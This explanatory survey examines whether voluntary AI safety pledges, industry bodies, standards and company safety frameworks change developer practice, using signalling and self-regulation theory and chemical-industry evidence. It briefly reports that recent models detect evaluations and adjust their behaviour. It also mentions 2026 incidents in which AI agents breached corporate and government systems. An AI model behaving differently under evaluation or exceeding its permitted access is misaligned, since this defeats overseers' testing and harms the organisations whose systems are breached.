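# Industry AI safety partnerships and published standards: evidence on whether they change company practice

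## Safety partnerships, pledges and standards, and what counts as a change in practice

Since 2016, companies that build artificial intelligence have signed government-drafted safety pledges, founded industry bodies, helped write technical standards and published their own rules for handling dangerous models. A *voluntary initiative* is any such pledge, body, alliance or standard that companies join without being legally required to, and a *signatory* is a company that has publicly joined one. Well-known initiatives include the Partnership on AI (2016), the commitments leading developers made to the White House in 2023, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026).

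These promises matter because there has often been little else governing the most powerful systems. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act and court oversight of sentencing software in the United States. The leading laboratories' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design of the six, but Rost kept them in the sample because they are the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems.

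Some people think joining a safety partnership or pledge changes how companies build and release AI, because members learn from one another and a public promise is awkward to break. Others think joining is mostly *symbolic adoption*, in which a company signs or publishes without changing what it does, and gains a better reputation and less pressure for binding rules. Both could be true, of different companies or of the same company in different years. Telling them apart takes care, because a company can keep a promise to the letter and still do nothing it would not have done anyway.

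### Five kinds of initiative

Voluntary initiatives fall into five kinds, and a useful way to distinguish them is by who could complain if a company broke its commitments.

In July 2023, seven companies made commitments to the White House that included testing their products before release. Nvidia and seven other companies added their support that September, according to Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, a post on Nvidia's own blog. The White House presented the commitments as a stopgap "until regulations are in place".

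An industry body is a standing organisation whose members answer mainly to each other. The obvious example among the leading developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023.

A technical standard sets out a procedure in enough detail for someone to check whether an organisation follows it. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify that it does. Certification does not require any particular model to meet a set level of safety.

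Members of a tool-building alliance, such as the Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance formed in 2026, produce shared software as well as promises. Outsiders can at least download the software and try it.

The last type is the *safety framework*, a company's published document on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company itself writes and applies the rules, judges whether it has kept them, and can change them. Some frameworks have included a *pause commitment*, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the company cannot control a stated risk.

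Partnerships, pledges and standards overlap. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, for instance, companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks.

| Date | Initiative | Who joined | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Partnership on AI (industry body) | Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft as founders; many non-profits and universities later | No |
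| July 2023 | White House commitments (pledge) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more in September | No |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum (industry body) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI as founders | No |
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy (safety framework) | Anthropic alone | No; the company can amend it |
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 (technical standard) | Any organisation that seeks certification | Only where a customer or contract demands it |
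| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (pledge) | Sixteen companies at first, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI | No |
| November 2026 | Paris Call (pledge) | Six governments and ten companies on Canada's list | No |

Companies keep many promises that no court would enforce, but when a promise isn't binding, most of the means of noticing a breach are missing. Rost, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, breaks accountability into three conditions: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand that the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Voluntary initiatives rarely have such a body, so accountability depends almost entirely on observation, and therefore on *external verification*, in which someone outside the company checks whether it carried out a promise.

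### A ladder of outcomes

Asking whether a pledge worked is too coarse, because a single pledge can have several effects. A promise to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, might have five different effects, each harder to achieve than the one before and usually harder to observe.

1. The company publishes a document, such as a policy that describes the test.
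2. A procedure exists. Named staff have the budget, the tools and the authority to run the test.
3. The company applies the procedure to a given model, and does so before release.
4. A decision changes. The company delays the release, withholds a feature or restricts who may use the model because of the result.
5. Harm falls. Fewer people are hurt than otherwise would have been.

Anyone can confirm the first step online. Evidence for the second and third steps usually comes from the company itself, unless an outside evaluator publishes findings or an employee speaks out. Adoption is symbolic when a company stops at the first step and lets the public believe it has gone further.

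Reaching one step does not guarantee the next. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so a company may run every test in its policy and learn less than it thinks. Harm may not fall even when a company does everything right, because a malicious user can get the same help from a rival's model or an *open-weight model* (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run).

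It seems that step four could settle the argument, and 2026 supplied some candidate cases. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that in the spring Anthropic held back general release of its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities and gave controlled access to people who defend computer systems. That was a changed decision made by a company. On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to take Mythos down, over the company's objections, and Anthropic restored access on 30 June. The takedown also changed practice, but it did not result from a voluntary initiative.

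In September, OpenAI announced that it would pause training of its most advanced models over safety concerns, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The announcement stays at step one until the training actually stops. Even then, we would need to know whether a published framework led to the decision, or whether OpenAI was responding to that year's series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that take actions such as running code or using accounts) broke into other organisations' computers.

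### What the company would have done anyway

Change should be measured against what the company would have done had it not joined, or the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe this directly, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published documents describing *red-teaming* (paid attempts to make a model misbehave) by more than fifty outside experts. Four months later, it promised the White House that it would test its systems before release, partly through independent experts. An auditor reviewing OpenAI at the end of that year could have recorded the promise as kept. But OpenAI was already using outside testers before it made the promise, so that finding would be almost no evidence of whether the promise changed its practice.

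The pledge may still have had an effect, because OpenAI's earlier practice is imperfect evidence of what it would have done later without the pledge. Competition might have pushed the company to cut outside testing for later models, and a public commitment might have made the cut embarrassing. In that case the pledge preserved an existing practice, and a simple before-and-after comparison would miss the effect. Early practice should therefore lower the credit given to the pledge, but not to zero.

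The same example points to a second problem, the *selection effect*. Companies that already test their models can easily meet a testing pledge, so they are more likely to sign it. Signatories will then look better than other companies even if signing improved no company's practices. Nvidia fits this pattern. On the day it backed the White House commitments, its chief scientist told a Senate subcommittee that the company already kept internal risk-management guidelines and had released a free tool for constraining chatbots that April.

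The selection effect can badly mislead a study that compares signatories with other companies only after a pledge. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that signatories put 70% of their new models through outside testing a year before the pledge and 80% a year after it, while other companies went from 20% to 30%. The gap is 50 points both times and both groups improved by 10, so none of the improvement can be credited to signing. A study that compares the change among signatories with the change among non-signatories is therefore much stronger evidence than one that compares the two groups once. But it will understate what the pledge achieved if the pledge also shamed non-signatories into testing more, which is partly what governments hope for.

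### The Paris Call, clause by clause

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about fifty heads of government, company executives, researchers and others in Paris and by video. The French presidency (Élysée) published the meeting's short declaration as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the full text also appears as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is the newest pledge in the table above and a good example to examine in detail.

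The test here is whether someone without access to a signatory's staff, premises or unpublished records could tell, a year later, if the signatory had kept its commitments. "Frontier" models are the most capable models at a given time.

| Promise | Who makes it | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | All | In part: it will exist or not, but there is no deadline to miss |
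| Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, and create a public repository | All | Yes, apart from what signatories class as sensitive |
| Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All | Only where such standards exist and someone reports on compliance |
| Clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Governments | Laws are public, but governments only "recognize the need" |
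| Disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | In part: publication is visible, omissions are not |
| Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | Developers | Barely |
| Put in place mechanisms to shut models down, including in training and internal use | Developers | No |
| Acknowledge the risk when users strip safeguards out of models | Developers | Nothing to check |
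| Work on a governance structure with independent oversight | Developers | In part, if the company publishes it |
| Share timely information on serious incidents | All | No: signatories "recognize the value" of doing more |
| Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Yes |

Outsiders can fully or almost fully check two of the promises. Governments alone make one of these, and governments, researchers and developers make the other jointly. Outsiders cannot fully check any of the promises that developers make alone.

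Qualifiers weaken the clause on independent evaluation. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", then "as appropriate", and finally in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last qualifier matters most because it lets a company honour the clause without changing anything, so the clause requires more or less what the company would have done anyway.

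The commitment to comply strictly with national safety standards, which sounds like the toughest in the document, adds to a company's obligations only where an authority has recognised a standard but left it optional. If a country has set no such standards, a signatory has nothing to comply with, and if it has made them law, the company already had to comply. How much the commitment adds will depend on what national authorities do next.

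The wording on shutdown mechanisms is firmer. Developers commit to implementing them, including during training and internal use, which outsiders can see least. Only an inspection or a leak would reveal that a company had not done so. The commitment covers operations "within their control", which excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Mistral AI, one of the signatories, releases such models.

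Incident reporting is the weakest part, given what had happened that year. The bold opening sentence commits all signatories to information sharing and early warning systems. Below it, they recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they do not commit to reporting any particular incident to anyone by any deadline.

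Official summaries were much firmer than the text. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) carried a post in which Macron wrote that he had secured "commitments from everyone" on three priorities, the first being better independent and public assessment of the risks. In the Élysée's account, as relayed in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers undertook to make evaluation by independent experts easier, and every "where appropriate" was left out. Readers of the news coverage could easily think the companies had agreed to more than they had signed.

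The signatories wrote of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" but set no dates for them. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French communiqué included no timetable or system of sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to anything in the statement, but said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that without regulators to follow up "it will never work", because such promises had not worked before. His claim about earlier promises is a strong empirical one. The Paris text alone cannot settle it and, as the table shows, would offer little help to anyone trying to test it.

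### Who signed, and who did not

Sources disagree even about who signed the Call. The Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), named six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Dutch government's page adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, lists only nine companies (Sakana AI is missing), and leaves out the civil-society groups. Its nine states are France and the eight countries whose leaders, by ABC Color's account, attended the meeting. The likeliest explanation is that someone turned a list of participants into a list of signatories. Late additions could also account for the three extra states, since the Call is open to new names, but a later list would be unlikely to drop a company.

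BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the governments of the United States and China had not signed the declaration, nor had Google or Meta. It gives no reasons, so it does not show that any of them refused. Neither official list includes Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. The US treasury secretary did take part in the meeting. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, the same day that twenty countries issued a joint call for stronger oversight. Given that speech, it is unsurprising that the United States had not signed, but the speech does not establish why.

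Google's and Meta's absence from the Paris list is harder to explain. Both had signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024, so a settled dislike of voluntary pledges was not the reason. Signing in Paris also did not separate the companies with clean records from the rest. Harvard Gazette listed OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed, and Google and Meta, which did not, among the developers whose rogue agents had breached corporate and government systems during 2026.

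## Why companies make safety promises: theories of signalling and self-regulation

Outsiders could learn little about how careful a company was from its signature on the Paris Call. Economists have worked out when outsiders can learn something from a company's action, and why companies might join a voluntary initiative even when outsiders learn nothing from it. A company may want to head off a law, for example, or protect a reputation it shares with its competitors. Each motive should produce different patterns in who joins, when they join and what they do afterwards.

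### When a signal is informative

A *signal* is an action from which outsiders can infer something about a company that they cannot see directly, such as how careful it is. The standard theory comes from the labour market. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can see how much education an applicant has but cannot tell before hiring how productive the applicant will be.

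In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold and a wage of 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is 1.5 units, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so they don't get the education. A more productive worker spends 0.75 for the same raise and gains 0.25. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

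By the same reasoning, a safety promise separates careful companies from careless ones only if it costs a careful company less than the benefit of being believed and costs a careless company more than that benefit. A *costly signal* is a signal that meets the second condition.

Suppose outsiders' trust is worth 10 to any company that wins it. A company can publish a safety report that independent inspectors check, or put out a press release saying it takes safety seriously.

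| Signal | Cost to a careful company | Its net gain if believed | Cost to a careless company | Its net gain if believed | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable report | 2 | 8 | 15 | −5 | Only the careful company |
| Press release | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | Both |

The report costs the careless company 15 because it would have to either run tests it has never run and fix the problems they found, or deceive the inspectors. If nobody checked, it might produce a similar-looking report for 3 and gain 7. The signal's value therefore depends heavily on external verification. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* gives an example of what such a report might cover: how far a language model could help someone create a biological weapon, how the company red-teamed it, and what the company did about the risk.

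AI may also be making it easier to imitate documents that no one checks. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models senders who prove their ability through the quality of something they produce. Less able senders save more by using AI, so they start using it first, and both types can end up sending the same thing. The model isn't specifically about safety reports, but a careless company can also use a language model to draft one.

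The press release doesn't work as a signal if both companies issue it, because outsiders then can't tell the companies apart and stop rewarding it. Both may keep issuing it because silence would look worse. Spence also found this kind of outcome. Suppose half the workers are of each type, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Every worker then gets the 0.4 units, since they cost at most 0.4 and raise pay by 0.5, and the employer can't tell the two types apart.

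Once every leading developer publishes a safety framework, publishing one could reveal little about a company, even though not having one would look bad. In its discussion of environmental claims, *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) classes endorsing a voluntary framework and publishing a net-zero pledge as costless signals. Its examples of costly signals include closing a coal boiler, which a public relations department can't do by itself.

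An informative signal need not change anything either. In Spence's example, the productive workers were productive before they enrolled. Similarly, a careful company that publishes a verifiable report was already careful, so the report reveals an existing difference between companies, which is a pure selection effect.

Signalling can leave everyone who takes part worse off. In Spence's example, two equally large groups of workers would all earn 1.5 without signalling. When education separates the groups, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive ones keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. Signalling also helps the employer match workers to jobs, a benefit that Spence acknowledged but left out of his example. Outsiders gain a similar benefit when they can identify the careful AI developers.

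A signal can also improve practice if a careless company is able to reform. Suppose that shared testing tools cut the careless company's cost of producing an honest report from 15 to 9. It would then gain 1 by doing the testing and publishing the report. The report would no longer separate the two companies, because both would publish and the careless one would have reformed. Spence noted that if education is productive enough relative to its cost, everyone will invest in it and it may stop working as a signal. When every company publishes, it is hard to tell from the reports alone whether they have all reformed or all learned to fake the report.

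### Four ways to make a promise costly

Spence assumed that job applicants would not build reputations for honesty because they are numerous and rarely return to the market. AI developers are few, and they deal with the same governments and customers year after year. Their promises can therefore be costly in another way, since breaking one may damage the company's reputation.

Scholars of international relations have studied this problem because states also need to convince one another of their intentions. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts costly signals into four mechanisms by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies these mechanisms to AI.

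| Kind of costly signal | When does the cost fall? | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification, or accounting for how data centres use AI chips |
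| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender recovers part of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

Reducible costs, the least familiar of the four, are paid up front but can be offset if the sender follows through. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters, which cost money now but reduce its losses if it carries out a threat to fight. Similarly, a developer that pays for a more interpretable model might recover some of the money through cheaper testing, but only if it goes on testing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest placing assets in escrow, which the sender forfeits if it breaks a commitment. They discuss how the United States could reassure rival states about powerful AI, but a company could also use escrow to back a promise to test before release.

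CSET also looked at AI companies. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and CSET described this decision as an installment cost. It considered OpenAI's published account of GPT-4's risks a weaker signal because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. A company can send contradictory signals, and outsiders may well give more weight to the one with larger commercial consequences.

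Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos in 2026 is a more expensive version of the Claude delay. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, reports that the company still published a 244-page account of the model on 7 April. According to the policy writer Dean Ball (quoted in Willison, 2026), developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week off the market costs them money. A press release costs far less. Anthropic may have recovered some of the cost through publicity, though, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is.

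Signing a pledge is at best a weak form of tied hands, because a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. Quek ran experiments on how much each mechanism adds to credibility. With tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs, low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones, and only high-cost signals were much more credible. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. If people judge companies as they judged the senders in his experiments, they will find a pledge with small penalties about as credible as one with none.

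Even a signal that works today can stop working as the stakes grow. Patell and Guest point out that a cost large enough to deter a state from cheating now may be trivial next to what it could gain with much more powerful AI. The same applies to companies. In the example above, the verifiable report would cost the careless company 15, so it would not produce one while trust was worth 10. If trust became worth 20, for example because a large government contract depended on it, the careless company would produce the report and pass as careful.

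They also argue that a sender who means to cheat may gain the most from being believed, as an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one by avoiding a preventive war. The same may be true of a careless developer. A law requiring thorough testing would cost it more than it would cost a developer that already tests, so it gains more by persuading lawmakers that no law is needed. Signalling theory usually assumes that both types benefit equally from being believed. If trust is worth 10 to the careful company and 20 to the careless one, a report costing 15 would be worth publishing only for the careless one, so it could not identify the careful one.

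The leaders of a state or company may also make a promise sincerely and then leave or change their minds. A signal sent in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence about the same company in 2026, even if it was strong evidence at the time. Patell and Guest note that standard models of costly signals assume the sender's character stays fixed.

### Promises that keep the law away

A company can also profit from a safety programme by *forestalling regulation*, which means using voluntary measures to make binding rules less likely or weaker. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls the threat of government regulation the most obvious pressure on an industry to regulate itself.

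Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explained forestalling using the theory of how established companies keep newcomers out of a market. In their model, the newcomer is the public and the market is politics. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so people do it only if the law would improve matters enough. A company that voluntarily cuts its pollution leaves less for a law to improve. If it cuts enough, a campaign is no longer worthwhile, and the company avoids the law by doing less than the law would have required.

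Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 40. A voluntary programme costs 5 and lowers the chance to 30%. The company's expected cost is now 35, with 30 for the law and 5 for the programme, which leaves it 5 better off. A programme that prevented no harm would save the company just as much, provided it impressed lawmakers equally.

By the same arithmetic, the company should stop when the programme costs more than it can save. If the chance of a law fell to 4% for some other reason, such as a change of government, even a programme that removed the chance entirely would save only 4 and cost 5.

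A modest but real safety programme can leave the public better off, whereas an empty one leaves it worse off by making a law less likely. Suppose a law would take effect after five years, then prevent harm worth 50 a year and cost the public 10 a year to administer. Its net benefit over ten years would be 200. If an empty programme lowers the chance that the law passes from 40% to 30%, the public's expected benefit falls from 80 to 60.

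Now suppose that the programme prevents harm worth 3 a year from the start, and that the company drops it if the law takes effect. It prevents harm worth 15 in the first five years and, since there is a 70% chance of no law, an expected 10.5 in the next five. The public's expected gain is 60 from the law plus 25.5 from the programme, or 85.5, slightly more than without the programme. The programme has only 6% of the law's annual effect, but because it starts at once, it more than makes up for a 10-point drop in the chance of the law.

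The advantage depends on the period considered. Over twenty years, with the same figures, the public expects 240 without the programme and 226.5 with it. Anyone who defends voluntary measures as a quick and cheap alternative to law is therefore assuming that the law would be slow, expensive or unlikely, which may well be true of some laws but not others.

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2015) make assumptions more favourable to self-regulation. In their model, a company's own measures benefit society as much as regulation would, without the cost of inspectors and paperwork. Both the company and the regulator prefer self-regulation to a law. But the company would rather do nothing, so it regulates itself only if it expects the regulator to act. The regulator wants to avoid the administrative cost, so it acts only if it expects the company to do nothing.

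Neither side can settle on a predictable plan. If the regulator were sure to wait, the company would never act, and if the company were sure to act, the regulator would wait. In the equilibrium each side acts at random, at an average rate that leaves the other just willing to wait. Those rates are:

- for the company, *r*(*s* − *q*)/*q*, where *r* is the discount rate, *s* is the yearly benefit of regulation and *q* is the regulator's yearly cost of administering it;
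- for the regulator, *rc*/*k*, where *c* is the company's yearly cost of regulating itself and *k* is the extra yearly cost that public regulation would impose on it.

If *r* = 5%, *s* = 10, *q* = 2, *c* = 4 and *k* = 2, the company acts at a rate of 0.2 a year and the regulator at 0.1. Some form of regulation arrives after 3.3 years on average, and the company introduces it two-thirds of the time. If the regulator's administrative cost, *k*, doubles to 4, the company's rate drops to 0.075. The average wait rises to 5.7 years, and the regulator has to step in 57% of the time. A higher administrative cost makes public regulation more likely because a regulator who wants to avoid the cost will tolerate more delay, and the company takes advantage of that.

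The company's delay in starting a voluntary programme cancels the regulator's whole saving. On average, the regulator does no better than if it had imposed regulation on the first day, while the company avoids the extra cost of public regulation. On this account, judging the programme means considering how long the company waited to start it as well as how good it was.

Companies sometimes yield to customer pressure without any threat of law. Egorov and Harstad give the example of the 1995 campaign against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage facility. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%, and the company gave in after two months. In their model, a boycott makes a company more likely to regulate itself if there is no active regulator, but makes public regulation more likely if there is one. Customers who cared enough about AI safety could therefore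 take over some of the law's role, though they would need to know which companies to avoid.

A pledge may also be a sign that no law is coming. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied schemes in which a government offers companies good publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Lyon argued that these schemes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out anything stronger, whereas earlier work had treated them as a low-cost way to pre-empt clumsy regulation.

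The White House commitments of 2023 could fit either account. Companies may have joined because they feared legislation, or the government may have asked for promises because it could not get legislation through Congress. The accounts differ over timing, since companies trying to forestall a law should volunteer when it is likely to pass, while governments should settle for promises when it is not. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, reports experiments with voters, activists and officials on a separate question, whether voluntary measures weaken demand for law.

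### Shared reputation and free riders

Outsiders often cannot tell the companies in an industry apart, so one company's accident can harm all of them. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, treat an industry's reputation as a commons, a shared resource that any one company can damage for the rest. They cite studies that found this effect in share prices. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, electricity companies' shares generally fell. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall. The founding chairman of the US nuclear industry's own safety institute said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

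Companies in this position have a reason, unrelated to signalling their own merits, to want a common safety standard, and it becomes much stronger after a disaster. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* recounts that the chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme after the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India. AI developers may face the same pressure if people who read about the agent break-ins of 2026 blame AI in general rather than a particular developer.

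Each company also gains if the others keep the standard and it doesn't. Such a company is a *free rider*, because it benefits from the industry's good name without paying for safety itself. To extend the earlier example, suppose a law that would cost each of ten companies 100 has a 40% chance of passing. Each company that joins a safety programme pays 5 and lowers that chance by one percentage point. If all ten join, the chance is 30% and each expects to pay 35. If one stays out, the chance is 31% and that company expects to pay only 31. Every company can make the same calculation, and if they all stay out, each expects to pay 40.

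Larger or more visible companies have less reason to stay out. If a leading developer's membership alone lowered the chance of the law by six percentage points, joining would bring it a benefit of 6 at a cost of 5, whatever other companies did. Shared reputation therefore gives the biggest companies a reason to found an industry body even when they expect smaller competitors to benefit for free.

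For a long time, many scholars thought that free riding would defeat any voluntary scheme. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom changed their minds with case studies of shared fisheries, forests and water supplies that users had managed themselves. According to Barnett and King, the successful groups could negotiate rules, observe whether members followed them, and enforce them. An industry body can usually negotiate rules, but observing whether members follow them is harder, and enforcing them may be illegal because antitrust law often forbids such bodies to control or punish their members. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has asked the US government to clarify when AI companies may coordinate and share information on safety.

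A company that joins without changing anything is also a free rider, and is harder to spot than one that stays out. Voluntary measures carry no penalties, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that a company can therefore decline to take part, claim to take part without doing what it promised, do only some of it, or do it in a way that nobody can verify.

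Companies sometimes join and contribute despite this. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* tests whether they do so to get something that non-members don't, or to sustain an institution that benefits the whole industry. Ten years of data from the chemical industry fit the second explanation.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes self-regulation as having two stable outcomes. Companies all behave well if customers can compare them and all behave badly if customers can't, and in either case no company gains by changing its behavior alone. An industry stuck in the bad outcome needs outside pressure. The paper's example is data-protection law, which makes breaking the rules cost more than keeping them. Once enough companies comply, others copy their successful peers. In this account, law can support self-regulation,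 whereas the forestalling account treats the two as substitutes.

Competition may make free riding worse among AI developers than in the chemical industry. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that voluntary restraint is unstable when the winner takes the whole market, because a developer that slows down while its competitors continue risks losing everything. How far AI development is such a race is debatable, and the argument applies much more to promises that could lose a developer its lead, such as a pause commitment, than to those that demand little, such as sharing a list of known risks. Competitive pressure should therefore weaken pause commitments first. In 2026 Anthropic loosened its pledge to delay risky models, a change that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* attributed to such pressure.

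### What each account predicts

A company can have several of these motives at once, and some observations fit nearly all of the theories. For example, careful companies may be more likely to sign under any of them, so finding that signatories look better than other companies is weak evidence for any one theory over the others.

The accounts differ most on what happens when the threat of binding rules recedes. That threat receded in the United States when the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' voluntary commitments. This fits every account in the table below, because leaving an old promise in place takes no effort. Data on the companies' safety spending and testing after the order was rescinded would be much better evidence.

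The table's predictions come from models that economists mostly built for workers, polluters and manufacturers, so they are inferences about AI companies rather than results. "Empty signal" refers to the press release in the first example, and "government stopgap" refers to Lyon's account.

| Account | Who joins? | When? | What changes after joining? | What happens when the threat of law recedes? |
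|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly signal | Companies that are already careful, for whom proof is cheap | When customers, investors or governments start to reward proof of safety | Little, unless joining stops a later cut or cheaper testing lets careless companies reform | Companies continue for as long as some other audience rewards the proof |
| Empty signal | Nearly everyone, because staying out looks bad | Soon after competitors join | Documents appear and practice stays the same | Documents remain, since they cost almost nothing, but companies neglect them |
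| Forestalling law | Companies that the law would cost most and that can influence its chances | When a law has a real chance of passing | Enough to satisfy lawmakers, which may be a modest improvement or nothing | Spending falls and expensive promises lapse |
| Government stopgap | Companies that can meet the goals easily and want the publicity | When opposition has blocked binding rules | Little | Little, since the threat was weak from the start; companies lose interest if the government does |
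| Shared reputation | Large, visible companies with most to lose from others' accidents | After an accident or scandal | Real improvement if members can check and penalise each other, and free riding if they can't | Companies continue while the public remembers the accident |

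## Measured effects of voluntary programmes in other industries

Researchers have tested some of these predictions on older industries, mostly by asking whether factories that joined a voluntary environmental programme improved faster than similar factories that did not. They can make this comparison because, since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly figures on how much manufacturing plants release of more than two hundred toxic chemicals. Plants that handle large enough quantities must report even if they have not joined a programme, so the figures cover both members and non-members, often from before a programme began.

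### Responsible Care and pollution

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in October 1989, after a decade in which favourable opinion of the industry fell by about half. The industry's main US trade association required its members to take part. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a programme that demanded little. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes listed more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets. The pollution code called for ongoing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

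King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of a typical facility of the same size and type.

The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than those that stayed out, which fits the idea that companies join to protect a shared reputation. They were also dirtier than others in the same line of business, so a single comparison of members with non-members would have made the programme look harmful even if it had no effect. This is the opposite of the selection effect that makes AI signatories look good.

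When King and Lenox looked at change over time instead, members improved more slowly than non-members. They then repeated the analysis allowing for fixed differences between companies, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. The second analysis is weak evidence, though, because it can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left after 1990, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 by 1996. Neither analysis gave any sign that members improved faster.

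Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over these years. After 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, the programme did some good that would make it look less effective in a comparison of members with non-members.

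Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, used instrumental variables to address selection. This method relies on something that pushes a company to join a programme but doesn't otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper because Dow has to do part of what the programme requires anyway. Dow's plant in Louisiana then enters the programme for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana, so plants like it can be used to estimate the effect of membership.

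"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to estimate that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample cut pollution by 4% a year on average, so the estimated increase equals about four years of reductions.

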